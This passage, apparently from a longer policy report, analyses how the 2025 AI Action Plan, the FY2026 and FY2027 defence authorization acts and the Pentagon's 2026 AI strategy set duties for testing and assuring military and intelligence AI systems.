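The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed the president's science and technology adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to write the plan. They had to coordinate with the economic and domestic policy advisers and the OMB director. Other agencies took part only if the science and national security advisers considered them relevant, so neither the Pentagon nor ODNI was guaranteed a part in the drafting. The plan had to serve a single stated policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

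The same officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked three days earlier. Where an action conflicted with the new policy, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind it, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. A testing policy that nobody identified as an obstacle therefore stayed in force. NSM-25, which Biden's order had called for, remained in force until June 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, described the new policy as a fundamental reorientation away from risk management. Its summary overstated the change by listing the revocation of all actions taken under Biden's order among the key provisions.

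The order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and Vought signed the new memorandum on use in April, slightly late. The plan was due to reach the president by 22 July 2025, and the White House published it the next day. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* reports that more than 10,000 people and organisations answered the government's request for ideas before the plan came out. It lists Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, as the plan's authors.

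The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted over 90 recommended actions. The law firm Akin, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), counted over 100. The plan is 23 pages long, so most actions get a sentence or two.

### The two recommendations on assurance

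AI assurance appears by name in a short part of the plan headed "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI policy, gives two recommendations under that heading:

- The Pentagon, in collaboration with NIST and ODNI, should "continue to refine" its Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits.
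- ODNI, in consultation with the Pentagon and CAISI, should publish an IC Standard on AI Assurance under ICD 505.

Almost any change to a toolkit would satisfy the plan's recommendation to the Pentagon, because the plan calls for refinement without specifying a version to complete or a fault to correct. Frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits are also mostly advisory. The recommendation does not mention the directive on autonomous weapons or the manual on operational testing, which bind testers.

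Still, the guidance matters to testers, especially for generative AI, which the manual does not cover. In July 2025, a team testing a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports had to rely largely on guidance.

ODNI's task is more definite, since an IC Standard has either been issued or not. Once issued, it binds the intelligence agencies. ICD 505 called only for periodic audits, but a standard could, for example, require an audit every 90 days and after every update, using test data the developers have never seen. The wording matters to the Pentagon because some intelligence agencies, including the NSA, are part of it and could face two conflicting sets of test rules if the standard clashed with the Pentagon's own.

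The plan does not define AI assurance or list what the standard should contain. ICD 505 was the obvious starting point, so Trump's advisers were in effect asking ODNI to write a standard under a directive that carried out Biden's memorandum, NSM-25. While NSM-25 remained in force, a standard consistent with ICD 505 would have had to follow the minimum practices in the memorandum's Framework. If a president withdrew NSM-25, ODNI would have to decide which of those practices to keep.

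### What "secure by design" includes and leaves out

"Secure by design" is a software security term for building protection into a product from the start, so that customers do not have to find and patch the holes later. Under Biden, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promoted this approach to technology companies. The news site CyberScoop described the Action Plan as building on that initiative, which some had praised for bringing the industry together and others had dismissed because the commitments were voluntary.

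The 2025 Action Plan says that adversarial inputs such as data poisoning and privacy attacks put an AI system's performance at risk, so the government must protect the systems it relies on, particularly in national security, from "spurious or malicious inputs". For example, an enemy might slip pictures of trucks labelled "empty road" into the vehicle finder's training data, and the software would learn to ignore those trucks.

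In a privacy attack, an enemy might query the software until its answers reveal which places the training photographs showed. Recall would stay at 75%, but the enemy would learn where the drones had been flying. The plan treats both attacks as threats to performance, but a tester who measured only performance would miss the privacy attack.

The neighbouring section of the plan, on critical infrastructure, goes somewhat further. It states that AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses should have instruments that detect shifts in performance as well as signs of attack. These would also catch shifts that no enemy caused, such as a drop in recall after snowfall. However, this is a general statement, and the plan assigns no agency to carry it out. The recommendations that follow are about sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities, and advising private companies.

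Kapusta and colleagues' definition of assurance covers much more than resistance to attack. Many of the failures that testers look for involve no attacker. If the vehicle finder misses trucks under camouflage nets in winter, its developers probably trained it on the wrong pictures. A security standard also has no obvious place for the problem of an analyst who receives more alerts than anyone could check, or for the question of whether an agency may lawfully act against a person based on the software's output.

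The heading left open what ODNI would write. The standard could cover more than deliberate attacks, since "spurious" inputs could include misleading data that nobody planted, and the Responsible AI Toolkit already follows all five of the Pentagon's ethical principles. A narrow IC Standard might require agencies to check where training data came from, test for poisoning and evasion, and log suspicious queries. A broader one might add tests on representative data, a minimum score for each use, and checks on how analysts use the output. These additions could catch a language model that invents a source in an intelligence summary, which the narrow standard might miss.

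Most outside readers interpreted the two assurance recommendations narrowly, as cybersecurity measures. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed both among "infrastructure-centric cybersecurity measures". Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described this part of the plan as an effort to remove vulnerabilities from the AI software that the government buys. The outline of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* encourages that reading. It puts secure-by-design technology in the infrastructure pillar, between cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and incident response, and puts evaluation and military adoption of AI in the innovation pillar.

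### Related recommendations elsewhere in the plan

Several other parts of the plan propose ways to develop the test methods that an assurance standard needs. NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines and resources so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations of AI "for their distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law. This suits validation, since an agency knows its users and setting better than a developer does. CAISI would also convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare ways of building evaluations. Separately, the plan gives CAISI the lead in evaluating whether the most advanced models could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, though these evaluations would not measure whether an agency's own system does its job.

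The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The programme would cover interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (ensuring that they remain under human control) and robustness (withstanding attacks), according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

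Interpretability could reduce the guesswork in testing. If researchers found that the vehicle finder recognises trucks partly by their tyre tracks, they could predict that it would miss trucks parked on bare rock, and testers could check that case first. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a collection of comments on the plan, Caleb Withers welcomed the proposal and argued that national security agencies should create demand for interpretable, controllable and robust systems instead of passively buying what companies offer. But it is uncertain when this research will produce usable results, and testers who have to judge a system next month need other methods.

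The plan also proposes a hackathon at which the Pentagon, other agencies and universities would have talented outsiders test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws. Participants can find faults that an agency's own testers would not think of, but their results cannot measure how often a fault occurs in normal use, because they look for faults instead of sampling ordinary cases.

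The plan recommends that the Pentagon establish an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground", a test range that would presumably rely heavily on simulation. A simulator could run all 72 combinations of conditions in the drone example thousands of times without risking an aircraft, and might expose faults that appear only when three conditions coincide. But the results would be of little use if the software reacted differently to simulated and real snow, so the department would first have to compare the simulator with actual flights. The plan asks the department to begin by studying the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements.

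The last of these recommendations calls for new technical standards for the data centres where the military and intelligence agencies would run AI on their most sensitive data. The standards are meant to ensure that these centres can resist the most capable foreign states. Security helps preserve the value of earlier tests, since an intruder who can alter a model can invalidate its results, but it does not show that the model was good to begin with. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST described a baseline standard with add-ons for higher security and said the drafters would weigh protection against construction delays and ease of upgrading.

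| Recommendation | Lead | Consulted or collaborating | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine the Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Pentagon | NIST, ODNI | None | None |
| Publish an IC Standard on AI Assurance | ODNI | Pentagon, CAISI | None | None, though the finished standard would bind intelligence agencies |
| Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | None named | None | None |
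| Hold meetings on building evaluations | CAISI | Federal agencies and researchers, as participants | At least twice a year, with no start date | None |
| Research interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | CAISI, NSF | None | None |
| Establish a virtual proving ground | Pentagon, with no office named | None named | None | None |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | Industry and, where relevant, federally funded research centres | None | None |
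| Remove three topics from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None named | None | None; use of the framework is voluntary |

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, oversees the plan's implementation, according to the House committee. The committee called him as its only witness in January 2026 and listed OSTP's coordination with agencies among its questions. An agency head who ignored the plan might therefore have to explain the delay to the White House, and OSTP might have to explain it to Congress.

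### What an agency would do first

Commentators disagreed about how binding the recommendations were. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described them as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). CSET called them proposals, but also wrote that the plan "directs" ODNI to publish the assurance standard.

NIST's wording suggests that an agency can treat the plan's recommendations as orders even though no law compels it to. On the web page for its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), NIST states that the plan "tasked" it with several actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin published in November, cites the plan as the "federal directive" behind the agency's work on AI incidents. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump told agencies in September 2026 to use in place of AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, noted that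 the legal definitions remained unchanged for the time being.)

The plan does not rank its actions, over 25 of which name NIST alone among the agencies involved, so the government still has to choose where to begin. Actions required by law or by orders with deadlines are likely to come first. On the day he published the plan, Trump signed three executive orders that carried out parts of it, on permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the language models that the government buys. CSET reported that the export order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to set up a programme. None of the three orders concerned the IC Standard, the Responsible AI toolkits or the proving ground.

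When tasks have no deadlines, an agency has most reason to start with those that it alone is responsible for and whose results others can see. The IC Standard is such a task, but the data-centre standards have four lead bodies, each of which can wait for the other three. Funding also affects which tasks agencies start first, because the proving ground and the DARPA programme need substantial budgets, which the plan cannot provide, while guidelines and meetings mostly take staff time.

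Agencies can also respond to the plan's recommendations with work already under way. In March 2026 NIST presented its existing projects under those recommendations. One was a set of experiments on hijacking AI agents, first published in January 2025, six months before the plan. NIST listed it under the recommendation to develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Using existing projects is sensible when staff are few, but it also lets an agency report progress on a broad recommendation without starting anything new.

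Several other parts of the plan favour speed. The Pentagon and ODNI are to regularly compare how far American national security agencies, competitors and adversaries have adopted AI, but the plan includes no similar comparison of how well the agencies test it. When the Pentagon has "successfully automated" a workflow, it should try to move that work to AI permanently and as quickly as practicable. The plan gives no criteria for success, and a permanent change fits poorly with the principle that assurance lapses when conditions change.

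OMB is to work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. The recommendation explicitly covers guidance documents, which include the Pentagon's toolkits. To defend a toolkit that hinders AI, officials would have to argue that the hindrance is necessary.

The IC Standard had no deadline, so an office could postpone it without missing one, but being slow to adopt AI could look bad in the next comparison. ODNI also had a practical reason to hesitate, since a standard built on NSM-25's practices might need rewriting as soon as the president replaced the memorandum. The plan's defenders could reply that it calls for the military's use of AI to be "secure and reliable", and that a binding standard written too early would commit agencies to immature test methods. The second point has some weight, because NIST itself says that much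 cannot yet be measured. But it is a better argument for a short first version with a revision date than for having no deadline.

### How far the plan broke with the past

The 2025 Action Plan presents itself as a break with Biden's AI policy. It says that Trump rescinded the Biden administration's "dangerous actions" on his first day, and that Biden's order had foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime". It calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Comparing policies on exporting AI chips and technology, Janet Egan of CNAS saw a "markedly different approach to AI leadership", but her judgement does not extend to testing.

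The plan kept most existing policy on assurance. It built on ICD 505 and called for the Pentagon to continue with Responsible AI under that name. CAISI was also partly a continuation. According to the House committee, it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. The committee found that many of the plan's proposals, including the one on evaluations, matched proposals that a bipartisan House task force made in December 2024.

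The case for testing also stayed much the same. Egan welcomed the plan's measures on AI incidents, citing nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. Officials under Biden had made a similar argument.

The larger change was in what the tests were meant to protect. NSM-25 required the government to protect "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" as it adopted AI. The plan's section on secure-by-design technology mentions privacy only as something that attackers threaten. The plan mentions civil liberties elsewhere, in a passage on scientific datasets. According to Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, experts expected when Trump took office that his AI strategy would put less weight on discrimination and more on the workforce and cybersecurity. The plan's treatment of assurance largely matches that expectation.

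In its most clearly political edit, the Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework divides the work into four functions: "govern" (setting an organisation's policies and responsibilities), "map" (identifying the setting and the risks), "measure" (assessing those risks) and "manage" (responding to them). It also lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being valid and reliable, secure and resilient, and fair, with harmful biases managed.

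The effect of this change depends on how NIST makes it. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so there was little to remove on that topic. References to climate change have hardly any bearing on whether a military system works. Diversity, equity and inclusion is harder to deal with because it can overlap with ordinary measurement. NIST could delete a few phrases and keep its advice on managing harmful bias, or it could drop fairness from the list of characteristics.

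The second choice would remove a prompt for testers to compare results across groups and regions, but they would still need to make the comparison. If the vehicle finder detects 90% of vehicles in one country and 50% in another, commanders in the second country have a bad tool, whatever the framework calls the difference.

The plan made NIST a collaborator on the Pentagon's Responsible AI documents, so new wording in NIST's civilian framework could carry over into them. The edit to that framework did not directly change the Pentagon's rules, and the plan did not ask the department to drop "equitable" from its five principles.

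NIST was slow to produce that wording. In March 2026, eight months after the plan, it still listed the revised framework as future work. On 7 April it released a concept note for a companion profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it also announced that version 1.0 "is being revised". Operators of power grids and water systems were thus about to get advice based on a framework that NIST was still changing.

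## Congress writes AI testing duties into law, December 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, nearly five months after the Action Plan. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defence policy, and most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of one, as Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, and section 218 creates an alternative test pathway for new software programmes to make testing more agile. A smaller group requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test AI, and a president cannot withdraw these requirements.

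### Section 1533: one framework for the Pentagon

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the main testing provision in full. The Secretary of Defense must establish a cross-functional team, drawn from many offices and led by the CDAO. Its members include AI and information technology chiefs from the military departments, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, along with the research under secretary and the services' heads of acquisition. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, is not on the list, but the Secretary may add members.

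The team has to write a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the department already uses, and guidelines for evaluating those it may use later. The framework must include:

- standards for how well models perform;
- requirements for documenting how developers built them;
- testing procedures, assessment methods and "time periods for validating" models;
- compliance with ethical principles;
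- security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services;
- procedures for using assessments by other agencies, so that the Pentagon need not repeat, say, a CAISI evaluation of a commercial language model.

Unlike the 2024 manual, section 1533 has no exception for generative AI, so the framework has to cover chatbots as well as the vehicle finder.

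Congress did not specify which ethical principles it meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) interprets them as the Pentagon's own five principles. If so, the department could change part of the assessment by rewriting them. The framework may also not bind every test office until someone more senior than the CDAO signs it, because the CDAO apparently cannot sign a Pentagon instruction.

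The act sets these dates:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary establishes the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary designates "functional leads", organisations responsible for AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and a governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary completes the assessment of all major AI systems |
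| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary chooses a part of the department to take over the team's duties |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

The Secretary must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. If the Pentagon finishes a step a year late, the deadline for its briefing also moves back a year. After the team ends, the committees are to receive annual reports on its successor for three years. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish any of this.

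### The vehicle finder under section 1533

Suppose 600 army analysts use the vehicle finder in a year to help plan operations. The Pentagon must first decide whether it is a "major" AI system, which depends on three conditions. The software must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is either in the government's high-impact security category or would cause serious harm if compromised. At least 500 people in the department must use the software each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or another department function, such as personnel management. The analysts' version meets all three conditions, assuming that an intruder in their imagery system could do serious harm.

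The version on the small reconnaissance drone might not count as a major system. If only 60 operators use it, it falls below the threshold, even when an artillery battery fires on the vehicles it reports. The act does not define a user, so the Pentagon can choose whether to count the soldiers who receive the pictures as well. Basumallik and colleagues warned that some of the most powerful and consequential systems might be available to only a few people. The definition also excludes systems still in research or testing. The framework is supposed to cover models in use generally, but the Secretary has a deadline only for assessing major systems.

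The next step is to find the functional lead. The Secretary chooses leads for their expertise, their stake in the field and their ability to set assessment standards. An organisation that specialises in imagery would be a natural choice for the vehicle finder. For business software, the act assigns the role to the CDAO.

The framework then determines how demanding the assessment should be, based on "ultimate use case-based risk", which the act does not define. For example, the team might require recall of 70% from software that helps a convoy choose a road and 85% from software that helps select targets. The vehicle finder, with its recall of 75%, would then pass for convoy planning but fail for targeting. These thresholds are hypothetical. Congress set neither of them, and the team could decide not to set any.

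Assessors would also check the model's training records, its security, and whether it meets the ethical principles. They would need to know how long the result remains valid, but the "time periods for validating" models could be limits on either how long a validation takes or how long it lasts. The difference matters for software that changes often. A developer that releases a new version every month would release 24 between the act's passage and the assessment deadline. The act sets a date for only one round of assessments, so any further round depends on what the team writes.

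Section 1533 also sets no consequence for a bad result. Under the Framework that accompanied NSM-25, which was still in force when Congress passed the act, an agency was not supposed to use high-impact AI that failed its tests. The team could put a similar rule into its governance structure. If it does not, the Secretary could assess the vehicle finder, learn that it misses a quarter of the trucks, brief Congress and keep using it without violating the section.

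### What the intelligence agencies must track and test

For the intelligence agencies, Congress amended an existing law, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, which dates from 2022. The current text is in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. An earlier amendment, in December 2023, had given the Director of National Intelligence one year to establish policies on AI, and ICD 505 followed about four weeks after that deadline. The policies have to include minimum guidelines for evaluating models, such as:

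- conditions for continuous monitoring, and for retraining or retiring a model that performs badly;
- performance objectives, and ways to enforce them in contracts with outside suppliers;
- how to audit models, and which documents the auditors should receive;
- when to test models for vulnerability to attack.

Some other requirements address problems that a test of a single model would miss. The policies must set guidelines for tracking the systems that depend on a model when an agency retrains or retires it. For example, if a second program estimates the size of an enemy unit from the vehicles that the vehicle finder flags, a new version of the finder that detects more trucks could make the unit appear to have grown. The policies must also set standards for documenting artificial training data, such as summer photographs to which a developer has added computer-generated snow. The director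 must review or revise every policy each year.

Section 6603 of the 2026 act added a requirement that the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the director designates, set testing standards "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for judging the performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness of models across common uses. The law gives machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples, so it covers software like the vehicle finder.

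Some of these nine qualities are easier to test than others. An agency can measure the vehicle finder's performance as recall on a shared set of photographs, and one aspect of fairness as the difference in recall between regions. Lawfulness depends on what the agency does with the results, which is usually a question for a lawyer. "Appropriateness" has no obvious unit of measurement. The law lists all nine as subjects for benchmarks and methods, so the officer will have to decide which need a score and which need a written judgement.

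The same officer must set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. An agency could then try a commercial translation model on secret documents before buying it. ODNI's policies must also apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. This may limit how far ICD 505 can exempt AI that anyone can use for free.

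Section 6602 requires the head of every intelligence agency to track and evaluate the AI that the agency buys or builds, using almost the same list of qualities as section 6603. It does not set how often agencies must do this or require them to report the results. It orders the intelligence community's chief information officer to provide model contract terms on data rights, which could help testers who need to see a supplier's training data. The officer also has until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could share. Sharing would save some testing, but an agency that borrows the vehicle finder for a different region would still need to validate it there.

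Congress specified in section 6603 that the new provisions do not authorise intelligence officials to direct a supplier to alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint. Officials can still report that a model's summaries are slanted.

The new duty overlaps heavily with the Action Plan's recommendation that ODNI publish an IC Standard on AI Assurance, and a good standard could satisfy both. The intelligence community has been legally required to set testing standards since December 2025, but neither Congress nor the White House gave a deadline.

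### Security rules for the Pentagon and its contractors

Two further sections deal with attacks on AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems against corruption and manipulation. It must also address threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. A report on the department's existing practices was due by 31 August 2026.

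AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends the security duties to companies. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. To make contractors follow the framework's best practices, the Secretary must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's additions to the government's purchasing rules, or "take other similar action". The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

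The framework also covers the software that evaluators use to judge whether a model is trustworthy. This is sensible because an intruder who alters the scoring program could make a model that is bad at finding vehicles look good without touching the model itself. But the Secretary must weigh the benefits of any security requirement against the cost of slowing AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, and requires only a status update to Congress within 180 days.

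According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1507 requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment capabilities or red teams (groups that imitate attackers) that support operational tests.

### Statute and presidential plan compared

The table compares the two main testing provisions with the Action Plan's recommendations on assurance.

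| | Section 1533 | 50 U.S.C. 3334m | The Action Plan's two recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke it | Congress, by passing another law | Congress, by passing another law | The president |
| Dates | Four deadlines from June 2026 to January 2028 | December 2024 for the first policies, then yearly reviews; none for the 2025 testing standards | None |
| Who receives reports | The congressional defence committees, as briefings | Nobody named | Nobody named |
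| Technical content | Topics for the framework, but no measures or minimum scores | Topics for the policies, nine qualities and three example uses, but no measures or minimum scores | None |

The law differs most from NSM-25 in how it can be revoked. President Trump ended NSM-25 with a sentence, but he would need Congress to repeal section 1533. He still appoints the officials who carry it out. Kraus pointed out that the Pentagon's approach to AI in early 2026 tolerated more risk than these provisions do, so the assessment framework might be less focused on safety than the law's text suggests. A weak framework would be hard to challenge, because the law requires performance standards but doesn't set their level.

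President Trump also set a deadline in NSPM-11, giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes so they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. That period ended in early October 2026, about eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, the Pentagon would coordinate the two efforts. Without coordination, it may decide how to buy models quickly before it decides how to assess them.

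The reporting requirement gives Congress some leverage, because the committees that receive the briefings also write the Pentagon's budget and can call its officials to testify. The intelligence law has no similar requirement for its testing standards, so although the law is more permanent, there is little outside pressure to finish the standards.

### Whether test duties belong in law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that oversight of military AI cannot be ad hoc and that section 1533 puts it on a "durable institutional footing". The group has a stake in the section because it helped to keep it in the final bill. But the fate of NSM-25 supports its argument. The memorandum's minimum practices were more detailed than anything in the 2026 act but lasted less than two years.

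Congress can also expand a law's requirements in later acts, as Basumallik and colleagues show with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief Congress on any change to the directive. The 2025 act required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to give notice within 30 days whenever it waives the directive, with an unclassified explanation. Congressional committees are now entitled to information that the Pentagon would not give reporters in 2023 about the senior review.

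The main argument against codifying test duties is that AI methods change faster than Congress can amend a law. If Congress had set a benchmark for language models in 2023, most current models might pass it easily, but testers would still have to run it. The intelligence law is already slightly dated because all three of its example uses are established tasks with fairly clear right answers, and it does not mention agents that plan and act over many steps. The examples do not exclude agents, but they do not show how to test them.

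This argument works well against putting scores and benchmarks in statutes, but Congress mostly avoided doing that. Basumallik and colleagues considered its restraint understandable. They objected more to undefined terms such as "governance structures" and to an 18-month wait for the framework when companies release new frontier models many times a year. Congress could have avoided both faults without fixing any test method in law by requiring the Pentagon to set a minimum score for each major use, explain it to the committees and revise it every year. For more prescriptive rules on autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues suggested an expiry date after one or two years, so that Congress would have to review them.

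### The bill for fiscal year 2027

The next defence bill includes proposals to deploy AI faster and to learn more from its failures. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the text that one of the committee's subcommittees proposed in May 2026. That text would have the CDAO create a "rapid deployment framework" meant to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. In that time, staff would have to connect each model to the department's systems, check its supply chain, test it against attacks and authorise its use. They could reuse evidence from earlier authorisations to save time.

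The framework would have to comply with all existing test requirements. This is currently a weak safeguard for new chatbots, because the 2024 manual does not cover them and the section 1533 framework is not due until June 2027. The CDAO would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, and report each year on progress towards the 30-day goal. The proposal would not require it to measure how many faults the evaluations miss.

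A second proposal in the same text would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, which could supply some of that information. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses. If the vehicle finder's recall fell from 75% to 40% after snowfall, the unit using it would probably have to report the drop. An official would then decide whether the problem needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In department-wide cases, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. Section 1533 has no comparable rule for systems that fail an assessment. The proposal would also protect people who report in good faith and require unclassified annual reports to Congress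 from 2027 to 2031.

The subcommittee also wanted the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons within a year and to cover AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. The existing directive does not cover unarmed drones, but under the proposal, a version of the vehicle finder intended for finding targets would need rules for approval, testing and periodic review even on an unarmed drone. The Senate committee's version covers autonomous weapons in much greater detail, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

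The full House committee approved its bill on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the bill included both the rapid deployment framework and the incident programme. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate bill the same month, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026).

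The war with Iran then complicated the passage of both bills. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July over the administration's handling of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the House version still contained the incident programme.

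By early December neither version had become law. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a temporary funding measure that Congress needed to pass by 11 December. Thune said the defence bill had "come together" enough to pass in such a package, but Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the parties had not settled military funding or limits on operations against Iran. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its AI provisions will need a new bill.

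## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Section 1533 puts the CDAO in charge of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but four months before it became law, the CDAO stopped reporting directly to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. On 14 August 2025 Feinberg placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office took over "authority, direction, and control" of it, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*.

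Feinberg wanted to unite AI strategy, development and use under one official, and presented the move as a way to carry out the Action Plan's push for adoption. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, who had led the CDAO's predecessor, thought troops would conclude that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected the move to bring laboratories closer to the battlefield. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had earlier reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly found that this arrangement had impeded its influence, and Congress later required its director to report to the Secretary.

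The move gave one official several roles in testing. The research under secretary already helped approve autonomous weapons and oversee their reliability thresholds. Michael now also supervises the office that manages the Responsible AI Toolkit and brings new models into service. He can quickly settle conflicts between deploying models fast and gathering evidence about them, but he is also accountable for deploying them fast. The operational test director, who advises the Secretary, remains outside this chain of command.

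Feinberg gave Michael 60 days, until 13 October, to deliver an AI strategy, and three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter (Breaking Defense, 2025). Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026, almost three months after the October deadline.

### Deadlines, waivers and measures

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force, starting with seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Users had to give a first demonstration of each project by 9 July 2026, and each project's leader reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael.

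The strategy also orders the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to give users the newest models within 30 days of public release. The department must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The House proposal for a rapid deployment framework would put a similar target into law.

Suppose staff need ten of the 30 days after a language model's release to install it on a classified network, and twelve to check its security. Testers then have eight days to find out whether it summarises intelligence reports as well as the version it replaces. That is feasible if they already have a reserved set of reports, an agreed way of scoring the summaries and software to run the test. They could hardly create all of these in eight days, so the 30-day rule makes preparation before the release more important, but the strategy does not order any.

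Hegseth is partly ambiguous about testing. He calls for the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a government network). Read literally, this could mean removing whatever delays tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing rules as obstacles too. He also directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

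Michael must set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". Section 1533 is a statute, so the board cannot waive it. The operational test manual gets its authority from Title 10, but many of its detailed steps, such as the data card, appear to be the department's own rules, which the board could waive.

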